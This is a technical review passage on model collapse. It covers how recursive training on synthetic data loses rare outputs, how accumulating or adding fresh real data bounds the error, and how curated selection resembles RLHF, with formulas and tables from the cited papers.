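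With many outputs, however, the entropy rule's estimate is too high. Each sample can be traced back to the earlier sample it copied. Any two lines of descent merge with probability $1/M$ per generation, so $j$ separate lines take about $2M/(j(j-1))$ generations to become $j-1$. These waits add up to about $2M$ generations before one line remains. By then every sample descends from the same ancestor, so all the samples are identical. For 1,000 equally likely outputs, the entropy rule would give nearly $14M$ with the same constant. Seddik and colleagues proved only that the average time is at least of order $M$ and at most of order $M^2$, but their simulations also point to order $M$.

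For the bird model with 100 samples per generation, the paper's lower bound is 62 generations, and the argument from lines of descent gives an upper bound of about 200. The hoopoe is more likely than not to disappear within two generations.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that total collapse poses virtually no present threat, because there are about a quadrillion tokens of public text and developers could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. Lowering the estimate to $2M$ does not change their conclusion. But a phrase with one expected copy still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, however large the corpus is.

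The relevant $M$ may also be much smaller than the corpus. Seddik and colleagues give each context (the tokens before the one to predict) its own table of probabilities. Only samples that continue a context count toward its $M$, and a long or unusual context may have very few, so collapse there can be quick. The problem is probably less severe in real networks, which share what they learn between similar contexts.

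### Do neural networks drift at the predicted rate?

Benati and colleagues tested their formula on a small neural network that learned to predict sequences with 30 possible states. They repeatedly retrained it on its own predictions, using 100,000 samples per generation, until one state disappeared. Across 100 random seeds, this took about 311 generations on average, and the distribution of times closely matched the theory. They conclude that resampling noise governed the timing regardless of the network's architecture, but they tested only one architecture, with plenty of data for a simple task.

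Gilestro found that networks can collapse more slowly or more quickly than drift theory predicts. Two kinds of sequence-generating network collapsed more slowly because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. Like mutation, this can bring back a lost output. An image autoencoder concentrated probability on its most common outputs and collapsed more quickly. When trained only on its own images of handwritten digits, it went from thirty distinct kinds of output to one within fifteen generations.

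Smoothing also makes tail loss harder to measure. A network that gives a little probability to everything may appear to keep every rare output while assigning most of them the wrong frequency. For such networks, Gilestro measures the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model. This direction penalises a model for giving too little probability to real outputs.

### The Gaussian case

A bell curve has no list of outputs to lose, so it loses its tails by narrowing. In each generation, the modeller draws $M$ numbers from the current curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses those for the next curve. Dividing by $M-1$ when calculating the variance makes the estimate correct on average. Suresh and colleagues write the step as

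$$\mu_{k+1} \sim N\!\left(\mu_k, \frac{\sigma_k^2}{M}\right), \qquad \sigma_{k+1}^2 = \sigma_k^2 \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{M-1}}{M-1},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k^2$ are the mean and variance in generation $k$, and $\chi^2_{M-1}$ is a chi-squared random number with an average of $M-1$. The variance is therefore multiplied by a random number with an average of 1, and its expected value never changes.

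The typical variance nevertheless shrinks. If the multiplier were either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability, the variance after two generations would be 2.25, 0.75, 0.75 or 0.25 times the original. These average 1, but three of the four are below 1. In the actual process, the logarithm of the multiplier averages about $-1/(M-1)$, so the typical variance is multiplied by about $\exp(-1/(M-1))$ each generation.

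With $M = 100$, the typical standard deviation falls by 10% in about 21 generations and by half in about 137. The probability in the tails falls much faster. Values at least three original standard deviations from the mean start with a probability of 0.27%. If the mean doesn't change, this probability falls to about 0.09% when the standard deviation has fallen by 10%, and to two in a billion when it has fallen by half.

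Suresh and colleagues proved that the chance of the standard deviation still exceeding $\epsilon$ after $k$ generations is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{4M-1}\right).$$

With 100 samples per generation, this guarantees a 95% chance that the standard deviation has fallen to a tenth of its original value by about generation 2,100. A typical run gets there much sooner, by about generation 460. Both figures grow roughly in proportion to $M$, so collapse is slower with larger samples.

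The mean also moves. Each generation adds $\sigma_k^2/M$ to its expected squared distance from its starting value. Since the expected variance stays constant, the expected squared distance is $k\sigma_0^2/M$ after $k$ generations, which grows without limit.

### Is tail loss what makes the error grow?

Shumailov and colleagues measure the error between two bell curves as the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations, which is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. They proved that the expected error grows without limit over repeated rounds of training, while the variance of the fitted curve goes to zero. The unlimited growth comes from the fitted mean drifting away from the original mean, not from the vanishing tails.

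Schaeffer and colleagues object that the wandering mean causes the divergence. They are right, because the difference between the standard deviations cannot grow forever if one of them goes to zero. They write that this part of the error vanishes, but for a single bell curve it approaches $\sigma_0^2$ in almost every run, which is still bounded. The changing width does matter early on. In the supplement's approximation for large samples, it accounts for about a third of the expected error.

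Averaging over runs also exaggerates how far the mean typically wanders. As the curve narrows, the mean moves in smaller steps, and Suresh and colleagues show that it eventually settles. For large samples, the median distance between where it starts and where it settles is only about 0.8 times the original standard deviation. The expected error still diverges because, in a small minority of runs, the variance happens to grow and the mean moves in longer and longer steps.

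Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, give an example in which the mean cannot wander at all. They assume that it is known and re-estimate only the variance. After $k$ generations, the expected squared error of the variance is

$$\left[\left(1+\frac{2}{M}\right)^k - 1\right]\sigma_0^4.$$

With $M = 100$ and $k = 1{,}000$, this is about 400 million times $\sigma_0^4$, while the typical variance is less than a ten-thousandth of the original. A rising average error is therefore poor evidence of tail loss, because anyone who looked only at that average might think the curves had become far wider, when nearly all of them had collapsed to a spike.

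### Decoding and biased estimates

Many decoding methods favour common outputs, unlike drift, in which every output's expected change is zero. Under top-p sampling, the model samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.95$, the bird model keeps the sparrow, robin and wren but loses the hoopoe in the first generation, no matter how many samples it produces. Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, has a similar effect, and the beam search in the OPT-125m experiment is an extreme case.

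These cuts can build up over generations. Suppose a distribution has very many outputs and each generation uses top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$. Even with perfect fitting and unlimited samples, the outputs that remain after nine generations made up only about 39% of the original probability. The process stops only when the rarest remaining output is too common to cut. A temperature below 1 makes rare outputs rarer without removing them, but drift is then more likely to eliminate them. All these methods reduce the expected total probability of the tail, whereas drift alone leaves it constant, and this difference could help researchers tell the causes apart.

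The estimation procedure can also be biased. Xu and colleagues describe recursive training as a random walk of the model's parameters, in which the sample size determines the length of each step and the estimator influences its direction. Unbiased steps partly cancel, so their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of generations, while the effect of a constant bias grows in proportion to that number. If the bias is a tenth the size of a typical random step, its accumulated effect matches the accumulated noise after about 100 generations.

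When fitting a bell curve, for example, plain maximum likelihood estimates the variance by dividing by the sample size $M$ instead of $M-1$, so each estimate is slightly too small on average. This roughly doubles the rate at which the typical variance shrinks. With 100 samples per generation, about 36% of the variance typically remains after 100 generations with the unbiased estimator, but only about 13% with plain maximum likelihood.

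### How a missing tail changes scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as the amount of training data grows. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines how this relationship changes when the data come from a model that no longer produces rare outputs. The paper assumes the original data follow a power law, in which the $i$-th most common item has probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. An item could be a word, a fact or a skill.

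Their simplest learner memorises the right answer for every item in its training data and fails on everything else. Its error is therefore the total probability of the items it has never seen. With $T$ real samples, the error shrinks in proportion to $T^{-(1-1/\beta)}$. For $\beta = 3/2$, halving it takes eight times as much data. If the training data instead come from a generator that produces only the $r$ most common items, the error becomes, up to constant factors,

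$$E \approx T^{-(1-1/\beta)} + r^{-(\beta-1)}.$$

The added term is the probability of everything beyond rank $r$. It does not depend on $T$, so the error levels off no matter how much synthetic data the learner receives.

A generator can have such a cutoff even if nobody truncates its outputs. If it was trained on $M$ real samples, those samples probably include only items up to a rank of about $M^{1/\beta}$. With a million samples and $\beta = 3/2$, that is roughly the 10,000 most common items, and the learner's error cannot fall much below 1%.

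Sampling at a low temperature $\tau$ instead makes the tail steeper, changing its exponent from $\beta$ to $\beta/\tau$, so the error keeps falling as data is added, but more slowly. (Dohmatob and colleagues attribute this to temperatures above 1, but their formula gives it for temperatures below 1.) With $\beta = 3/2$, halving the error takes about ten times as much data at $\tau = 0.9$, compared with eight times as much at $\tau = 1$. After nine generations at $\tau = 0.9$, with perfect fitting, halving the error would take over 200 times as much data.

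Dohmatob and colleagues add the same penalty at each generation, so the extra error grows linearly. This is too pessimistic for drift alone, because the first sample removes many of the outputs most at risk. Suresh and colleagues' survival formula implies much slower growth. With $\beta = 3/2$, the probability of the missing items after nine generations is about 1.7 times what it was after one.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested real networks. They trained a transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task in which large divisors are rare. When trained on another model's answers, it failed to learn some divisors that it could learn from clean data. They then fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia. In each generation, the model took the first 96 tokens of a passage and generated the next 32 to train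 the next model. Extra data helped later generations less, as the theory predicts. But the researchers generated the text with top-p sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the damage came from drift.

### Conditions for tail loss

A rare output is likely to disappear from a recursive loop if nothing reintroduces it, such as fresh human data or a network that gives some probability to unseen outputs, and at least one of these conditions holds:

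- The output has few copies in each generation compared with the number of generations, so drift is likely to remove it.
- The decoding method cuts off improbable outputs or makes them rarer in each round.
- The training procedure consistently underestimates rare outputs or the spread of the data.

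## When is collapse avoided?

A model's error does not grow without limit if developers keep the original human data alongside the synthetic data, or add fresh human data in every generation. The error can still settle above its starting level, and synthetic data in the training set can mean that adding more data barely improves the model. Researchers who disagree about whether collapse is avoidable often agree on these facts but differ on which of them count as "collapse".

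### Replace and accumulate in linear regression

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the replace and accumulate regimes in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its true label is $x \cdot w^*$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights $w^*$ from $T$ real examples by least squares. It then relabels the same inputs, adding new noise with the same variance, and the next model learns from those labels.

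Under replacement, each model's estimate equals the previous estimate plus a new error, $\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n$. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. Counting the model trained on real data as the first, the $n$th model has a test error of

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n.$$

Gerstgrasser and colleagues take this formula from earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe. Their own contribution is the formula for accumulation, where the $n$th model trains on $n$ batches of labels. Its estimate is the average of the estimates from the separate batches. The first $n-1$ batches average to $\hat w_{n-1}$, and the newest gives $\hat w_{n-1} + e_n$, so

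$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + (\hat w_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}.$$

The new error now enters at $1/n$ of its full size, and its square at $1/n^2$. The total is

$$E_n^{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;<\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Since $\pi^2/6$ is about 1.645, the error never exceeds the first model's by more than 64.5%, even though the share of real data falls towards zero.

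Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a dataset that grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model. The errors then add up as $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows slowly but without limit. Xu and colleagues proved that, for unbiased estimates, avoiding collapse without older data requires the sample size to grow faster than linearly with the number of generations. If the $i$th dataset were $i^2$ times as large as the first, the sum would again stay below $\pi^2/6$, but the tenth generation would need 100 times as much data as the first.

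The table applies the same arithmetic to estimating an average. It gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Training data for each model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's outputs only (replace) | 10 | 100 |
| Latest model's outputs only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| A fixed-size random sample of everything accumulated | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Everything accumulated | 1.55 | 1.63 |
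| The original real data plus an equal amount from the latest model | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Fresh real data plus an equal amount from the latest model | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accumulated real data only | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Under accumulation, the hundredth model trains on a hundred times as much data as the first, yet its error is 63% higher. If all that data were real, its error would be a hundredth of the first model's. The synthetic data contain no information about the real average beyond what was in the original sample, so accumulation can at best keep the error bounded here.

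### Rare outputs under accumulation

These formulas describe an average, so they do not show what happens to rare outputs, but a table of frequencies does. If an output appears once in a large original dataset, accumulation keeps that copy, so drift can never remove the output completely. Its share stays the same on average, and the standard deviation of its final share is about 80% of the starting share. Accumulation cannot bring back an output that the original sample missed.

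Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Collapse or Thrive?* that when bell curves are fitted repeatedly, accumulating data limits both how much the curve narrows and how far its mean drifts. With 100 samples per generation, their formula gives a final expected variance of about 98% of the original. The mean's expected squared distance from its starting point levels off at about 1.6% of the original variance, instead of growing without limit.

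### Language models trained from scratch

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it. They then trained a new model from scratch on the result. The table shows the loss on original stories, where lower is better. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.2 and 2.91 to one of about 18.

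| Model | First model | 4th, accumulate | 4th, replace | 10th, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| The same, with a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
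| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Replacing earlier data with the latest model's stories made every model worse, and a low temperature made the damage far greater. Even when the synthetic dataset grew to the same size as the accumulated one but contained only the latest model's stories, the smallest GPT-2's loss rose to 2.18 by the fourth model.

The loss fell under accumulation, but this is weak evidence that the models learned anything from the synthetic stories. Each model made a single pass through its data, so a larger dataset also meant more training. With a fifth of the stories, three passes over the original data alone lowered the loss to 1.99, compared with 2.28 after four generations of accumulation.

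The "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. Simple stories in a narrow style probably have fewer rare forms to lose than ordinary human text. The sampler may also have contributed to the decline under replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated their text with vLLM, and Liu and Han found that reusing seeds in vLLM can cause fast collapse.

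Accumulation did less well on images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on photographs of celebrities, and the test error kept rising under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories. The last model could still reconstruct glasses in real photographs, so it could still represent them but had mostly stopped generating them. This loss of detail looks like early collapse, although the paper presents the experiment as evidence that accumulation works.

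In an earlier study by Martínez and colleagues, image models deteriorated quickly even though data accumulated across generations. This seemed to happen only when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as the existing dataset contained.

### Accumulation with a fixed training budget

Full accumulation requires every model to train on more data than the one before it. Training sets have grown so far, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3, but this may not continue. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size.

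In one test, they fine-tuned Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on HelpSteer2, a set of about 12,500 instructions and responses. They ran similar tests on small language models trained from scratch, on linear regression and on two simpler kinds of model. In all five settings, the loss with a fixed budget was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement.

In their 2024 preprint, Kazdan and colleagues say that the loss with a fixed budget appears to plateau. In the abstract of the published version, *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), they instead describe "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation". About 20 generations of fine-tuning are too few to show which description is right in the long run. If the task is to estimate an average, the error levels off at about 2.9 times the first model's error, because each generation changes the growing pool of data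 less than the one before.

The effect on tails differs from that of replacement. A model may fail to learn a rare output because its training subset contains no copy of it, but the output remains in the pool, and a later model's subset may include it.

Kazdan and colleagues then tested whether the number of real examples matters more than their share of the training data. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 on combinations of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to 40,000 synthetic ones. The number of real examples alone explained 59% of the variation in test loss, compared with 34% for their share. With 1,024 or fewer real examples, a small amount of synthetic data improved the model. With more than 1,024, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse, and in some cases removing all the synthetic data helped more than doubling the real data did.

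### Keeping old human data or adding new

In a 2023 study of image generators, Sina Alemohammad and colleagues distinguished three training loops. In the fully synthetic loop, each model trains only on synthetic data. The synthetic augmentation loop also includes a fixed set of real data, and the fresh data loop adds new real data every generation. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), they found that only the fresh data loop avoided degradation.

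The calculation for an average gives the same ordering. If the original data make up half of every dataset, the error levels off at 1.33 times the first model's. If fresh real data make up that half instead, the error falls to 0.67 times the first model's, because the synthetic half carries information from real data that earlier generations used and discarded. Keeping all the real data would be better still, but a lab that has lost access to its older data can recover some of that information from the synthetic data.

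Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved a more general result for the augmentation loop. Repeated training stays close to the best available model if the first model already approximates the real data well and the ratio $\lambda$ of synthetic to real data is small enough.

When the model is just an average, each round multiplies the previous model's deviation from the real data by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of synthetic to real data. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, half of an old error remains after one round and about a thousandth after ten. With nine times as much synthetic data, 90% remains after one round and 35% after ten. For more complicated models, the error is only guaranteed to fade near the best model, so the first model has to be good.

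Bertrand and colleagues tested this on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. When they repeatedly retrained one on its own pictures of faces, the pictures degraded. When they used half real and half synthetic data, the pictures were about as good as when they retrained on real data alone.

Developers can also weight the two kinds of data differently. Suppose each generation has equal amounts of fresh real data and synthetic data, and the real half gets weight $w$. For an average, the long-run error relative to that of a model trained on the real half alone is

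$$\frac{w^2+(1-w)^2}{1-(1-w)^2}.$$

The error is smallest when $w^2 + w = 1$, which gives $w \approx 0.618$, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The minimum error is also 0.618, compared with 0.667 under equal weights. *Golden Ratio Weighting Prevents Model Collapse* is named after this number. The gain is small, so having fresh data matters much more than weighting it perfectly.

### How little real data is enough?

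In May 2026, news outlets including Live Science (*How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*) reported that a single human-made data point could prevent model collapse. The claim comes from a paper in *Physical Review Letters*. Its preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes bell curves and biased coins.

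In this training loop, each model trains on $M$ samples from the previous model and $m$ samples from an outside source. Maximum-likelihood training always ends in collapse when $m = 0$, but $m = 1$ can be enough to avoid it, even if $M$ is enormous. The press summary omits that the outside sample has to be added in every generation, so adding one human data point only once would not prevent collapse.

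Avoiding collapse also means something weak here. Jangjoo and colleagues show that the model's parameters $\theta$ keep moving, and that in the long run they follow the distribution

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\!\big(-2m\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,f_\theta)\big),$$

where $q$ is the real source and $f_\theta$ is the model. They count the model as collapsed if no such distribution exists. The expression has the same form as the likelihood of $2m$ typical real observations. After many generations with one outside sample each, the model is therefore about as accurate as one that has seen two real samples.

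Suppose the real source is a fair coin, and each generation adds one real toss to a very large number of synthetic ones. The model's probability of heads then wanders without getting stuck at 0 or 1. In the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere between them, which makes it nearly useless as an estimate of the real coin's probability.

Preserving rare outcomes takes more real data. In the bird model, where the hoopoe's true probability is 0.01, including one real sample per generation leaves its estimated probability below one in ten thousand about 85% of the time. The most likely estimate rises above zero only when each generation includes more than 50 real samples, which means an average of more than one real hoopoe every two generations.

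Jangjoo and colleagues found that a prior, which pulls the parameters towards values chosen in advance, can also prevent collapse without any outside data. It did so in a model of interacting magnetic spins but not in a model of random counts, which still converged to zero. The KL penalty plays a similar role in reinforcement learning. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that their analysis assumes many more samples than parameters, which is far from true of large neural networks. Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026) reports similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network.

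*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches compatible conclusions for bell curves fitted to a mixture of real and synthetic data when nobody knows which is which. The estimates converge to the true values if the share of real data is fixed above zero, or if it shrinks towards zero slowly enough. The estimated mean converges more slowly as the real share falls.

If every generation trains on $N$ samples and a small share $p$ of them are fresh real data, then by a rough calculation the estimated average ends up about as accurate as one based on $2pN$ real samples. When 1% of the data is fresh, that is equivalent to 20 million real samples for a dataset of a billion, but only 20 for a dataset of 1,000. The percentage of real data alone is therefore a poor guide to whether collapse will be avoided.

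Other papers give thresholds. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves that a model over a fixed list of categories stays within a bounded distance of a stable point if the ratio of human to synthetic data is high enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* says that the maximum safe share of synthetic data depends on the task. These results need not conflict with convergence for any positive share of human data, because a proof that one ratio is sufficient does not show that a lower one fails, and a practical limit depends on how much error the developers will accept.

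### Strong Model Collapse

The pessimists' best reply concerns the value of more data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, consider a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic examples and ask what happens as the dataset grows. They again use linear regression, but the synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from the real ones. Let $p$ be the synthetic share, and let $c^2$ be the average squared difference between the two rules' labels. When the total number of examples $n$ is much larger than the number of dimensions $d$, the test error is approximately

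$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2.$$

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more data. The second doesn't depend on $n$. It arises because the model fits a blend of the real and synthetic rules, which differs from the real rule by a fraction $p$ of the difference between the two.

According to the abstract, as little as 1% synthetic data can cause this. The formula supports that claim, but the floor may be very low. If $\sigma^2$ and $c^2$ are both 1, the floor is 0.0001 at a 1% share, and sampling error falls that low only with 10,000 examples per dimension. At a 10% share, the floor is 0.01, which sampling error reaches with 100 examples per dimension.

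Giving the synthetic data a smaller fixed weight lowers the floor but doesn't remove it. As the amount of real data grows, the best weight for the synthetic data approaches zero. This differs from the golden-ratio result because that loop discards its old real data, so the synthetic data preserve useful information from them. Here, all the real data are still available, so the synthetic data add only bias.

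Dohmatob and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using BabiStories, a reproduction of TinyStories. They trained a generator on the stories and mixed its output with the originals. Moderate amounts of synthetic data slowed the improvement from additional tokens. Dohmatob and colleagues expect the curves to flatten eventually, but for language models the experiment is more direct evidence of slower progress than of a floor. In a test with only synthetic data, deeper models did better than shallower ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond about 30 billion.

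The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that synthetic data stay equally inaccurate as the dataset grows. If the generator also improves with more data, so that $c^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the second term shrinks as fast as the first and the floor disappears. The second is that any data whose distribution differs from the test distribution counts as synthetic. Human text from the wrong subject or period would also count, so the theorem describes the harm from mismatched data in general, including a model's outputs.

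### The same plateau under two definitions

*Strong Model Collapse* and the $\pi^2/6$ bound predict much the same curve, although they sound like opposite results. Under accumulation, the synthetic share approaches 1, and the synthetic rule differs from the real one by roughly the first model's error. With these values, the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues gives a plateau near the first model's error, which is what Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved.

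Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that collapse is avoided because the error is bounded, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it persists because more data no longer help. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) offers better terms. It calls degradation "mitigated" if performance levels off without beating the first model's, and "prevented" only if the training loop avoids it altogether. In these terms, accumulation mitigates collapse in the regression model, and fresh real data can prevent it.

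Some disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Nobody knows how quickly the gap between synthetic and real text shrinks as generators improve. You also can't tell from average loss whether the rarest material has disappeared, and the faces without glasses are a reason to take that problem seriously.

### Changing the loss function

Some researchers try to slow collapse by changing how a model learns from mixed data. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that tested one such method, truncated cross-entropy. It gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts with great confidence, so training focuses more on less predictable ones.

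According to Parker, models trained this way tolerated a proportion of synthetic data more than 2.3 times as high before showing the usual signs of collapse. This would delay collapse but not prevent it. The method counteracts a bias towards common outputs, such as the bias from low-temperature sampling, but it cannot teach a model about outputs absent from the data.

### Models that train on one another

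Web text comes from many models, so a new model is likely to train on its competitors' outputs as well as its predecessors'. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) address this case.

Suppose that $K$ models each produce $M$ outputs per generation, and that each new model trains on $M$ random draws from the combined pool. An output that one model has lost can return through another model's outputs. The analogy with genetic drift suggests that the group as a whole drifts like a single model with $KM$ samples, so ten models would take about ten times as long as one to reach total collapse.

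The models also become alike almost immediately, since they all learn from the same pool. If one started with unusual knowledge, the others can pick it up, but the differences between models shrink and no longer preserve the group's variety. Shared biases are worse than drift in this setting. If every developer samples at a low temperature, adding more models does not slow the loss of variety.

### How much web text is machine-written?

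Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI-text detector on 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. It found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of all the pages and in over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms may account for about one percentage point. The figure for recent pages covers only those with a detectable publication date. According to Pew Research Center, which conducted the study, these make up 10% to 15% of pages and are not a random subset of the web.

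In early 2026, the share was about 9% for .com pages, 5% for .org pages and 1% for .edu and .gov pages. Developers can therefore reduce contamination by choosing which sites they use, or by using older crawls, which contain very little of it.

The web as a whole is much closer to accumulation than to replacement, because new pages mostly join the old ones, and people keep writing new text. Pretraining is therefore unlikely to show the unlimited growth in error seen in the replace experiments. Slower improvement and the loss of rare material are more plausible. Both are likely to be worst for recent events and for subjects with few human authors, where a model cannot rely on older text. A 10% average across English pages is weak evidence of the share in any such niche or in other languages.

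Laboratories also produce synthetic data on purpose, and how they do this may end up mattering more than accidental contamination. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes NVIDIA's framework for generating such data, and the company's related datasets include synthetic personas "aligned to real-world distributions". Starting from a realistic spread of people adds outside information and makes the generator cover cases it would rarely produce unprompted. Rewriting human documents has a similar effect, since each output starts from a real text.

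These practices differ from the simple recursive loop in ways that should slow the loss of tails. They still depend on varied human sources, and a model can make unusual material more ordinary when rewriting it. Developers also usually check the outputs and discard some before training, so both selection and drift change the data.

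## What happens when outputs are selected before they are reused?

Selection can make a rare output common if it scores well, but over many rounds, everything that scores below the best gradually disappears. This happens even with unlimited samples and perfect fitting, so this loss of variety is separate from drift. A model can therefore get much better at a task while the range of its answers narrows.

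### Picking one output from several

Many image generators produce several pictures for each prompt and let the user choose one. Midjourney offers four, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge. If developers train the next model on such a dataset, the users' taste shapes it, even if nobody intended to train on preferences.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, turned this into a mathematical model. In each round, the current model $p_t$ produces $K$ outputs, and a person picks output $x_k$ with probability

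$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}},$$

where the reward $r$ describes people's taste. This extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to $K$. The next model then fits the distribution of the picks exactly.

To find the new probability of an output $x$, suppose that $x$ is one of the candidates and average over its $K-1$ rivals $y_j$. Since $x$ could be in any of the $K$ positions, one round multiplies its probability by

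$$H_K(x) = K\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + w(y_1) + \dots + w(y_{K-1})}\right], \qquad w = e^{r}.$$

When $K$ is large, the denominator is close to $K$ times the average of $e^r$ over the model's outputs. The two factors of $K$ then cancel, which leaves

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}[e^{r(y)}]}.$$

Each round therefore multiplies every output's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. After $t$ rounds, $p_t(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$.

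This distribution has the same form as the exact solution of the KL-penalised RLHF objective, with $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. So $t$ rounds of picking and retraining give the same distribution as RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$ and the first model as the reference. Five rounds correspond to $\beta = 0.2$, and ten to $\beta = 0.1$. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising because the loop contains only maximum-likelihood training on the picked outputs. The two procedures differ in the long run because RLHF with a fixed $\beta$ and reference model has a fixed optimum, while each extra round of picking is equivalent to lowering $\beta$.

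### Three answers over ten rounds

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The most common one is poor and earns a reward of 0, and the other two are equally good and each earn 1. In the limit of many candidates, the probabilities of the three answers change as follows.

| Round | Common, poor | Less common, good | Rare, good | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.52 |
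| 1 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.023 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.406 | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.849 | 0.094 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.47 |

By round 5, the rare good answer is more than nine times as common as it was at the start, and the poor one has nearly vanished. The ratio between the two good answers stays at nine to one because every round multiplies both by the same number. Entropy more than doubles in two rounds and then falls below its starting value. Selection could therefore appear to increase variety in a short run of an experiment and to reduce it in a longer one.

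Fewer candidates make selection slower without changing its direction. If people chose between only two answers at a time, the probabilities after five rounds would be about 0.53, 0.42 and 0.05.

The ratio stays the same only if the two good answers earn exactly the same reward. If people liked the rare one slightly less, so that it earned 0.9, each round would multiply its ratio to the other good answer by $e^{-0.1}$, halving it about every seven rounds. After 50 rounds, the ratio would be about 1 to 1,300 instead of 1 to 9, so the rare answer would nearly disappear even though people liked it almost as much.

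Real datasets are finite, so each output's share also drifts at random from one round to the next. Selection helps protect a rare good answer from this drift while the answer's share is growing. Once nearly all the outputs are equally good, the answer's multiplier is close to 1, and drift can remove it like any other rare output.

### Where repeated selection ends

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^r$ rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance:

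$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}.$$

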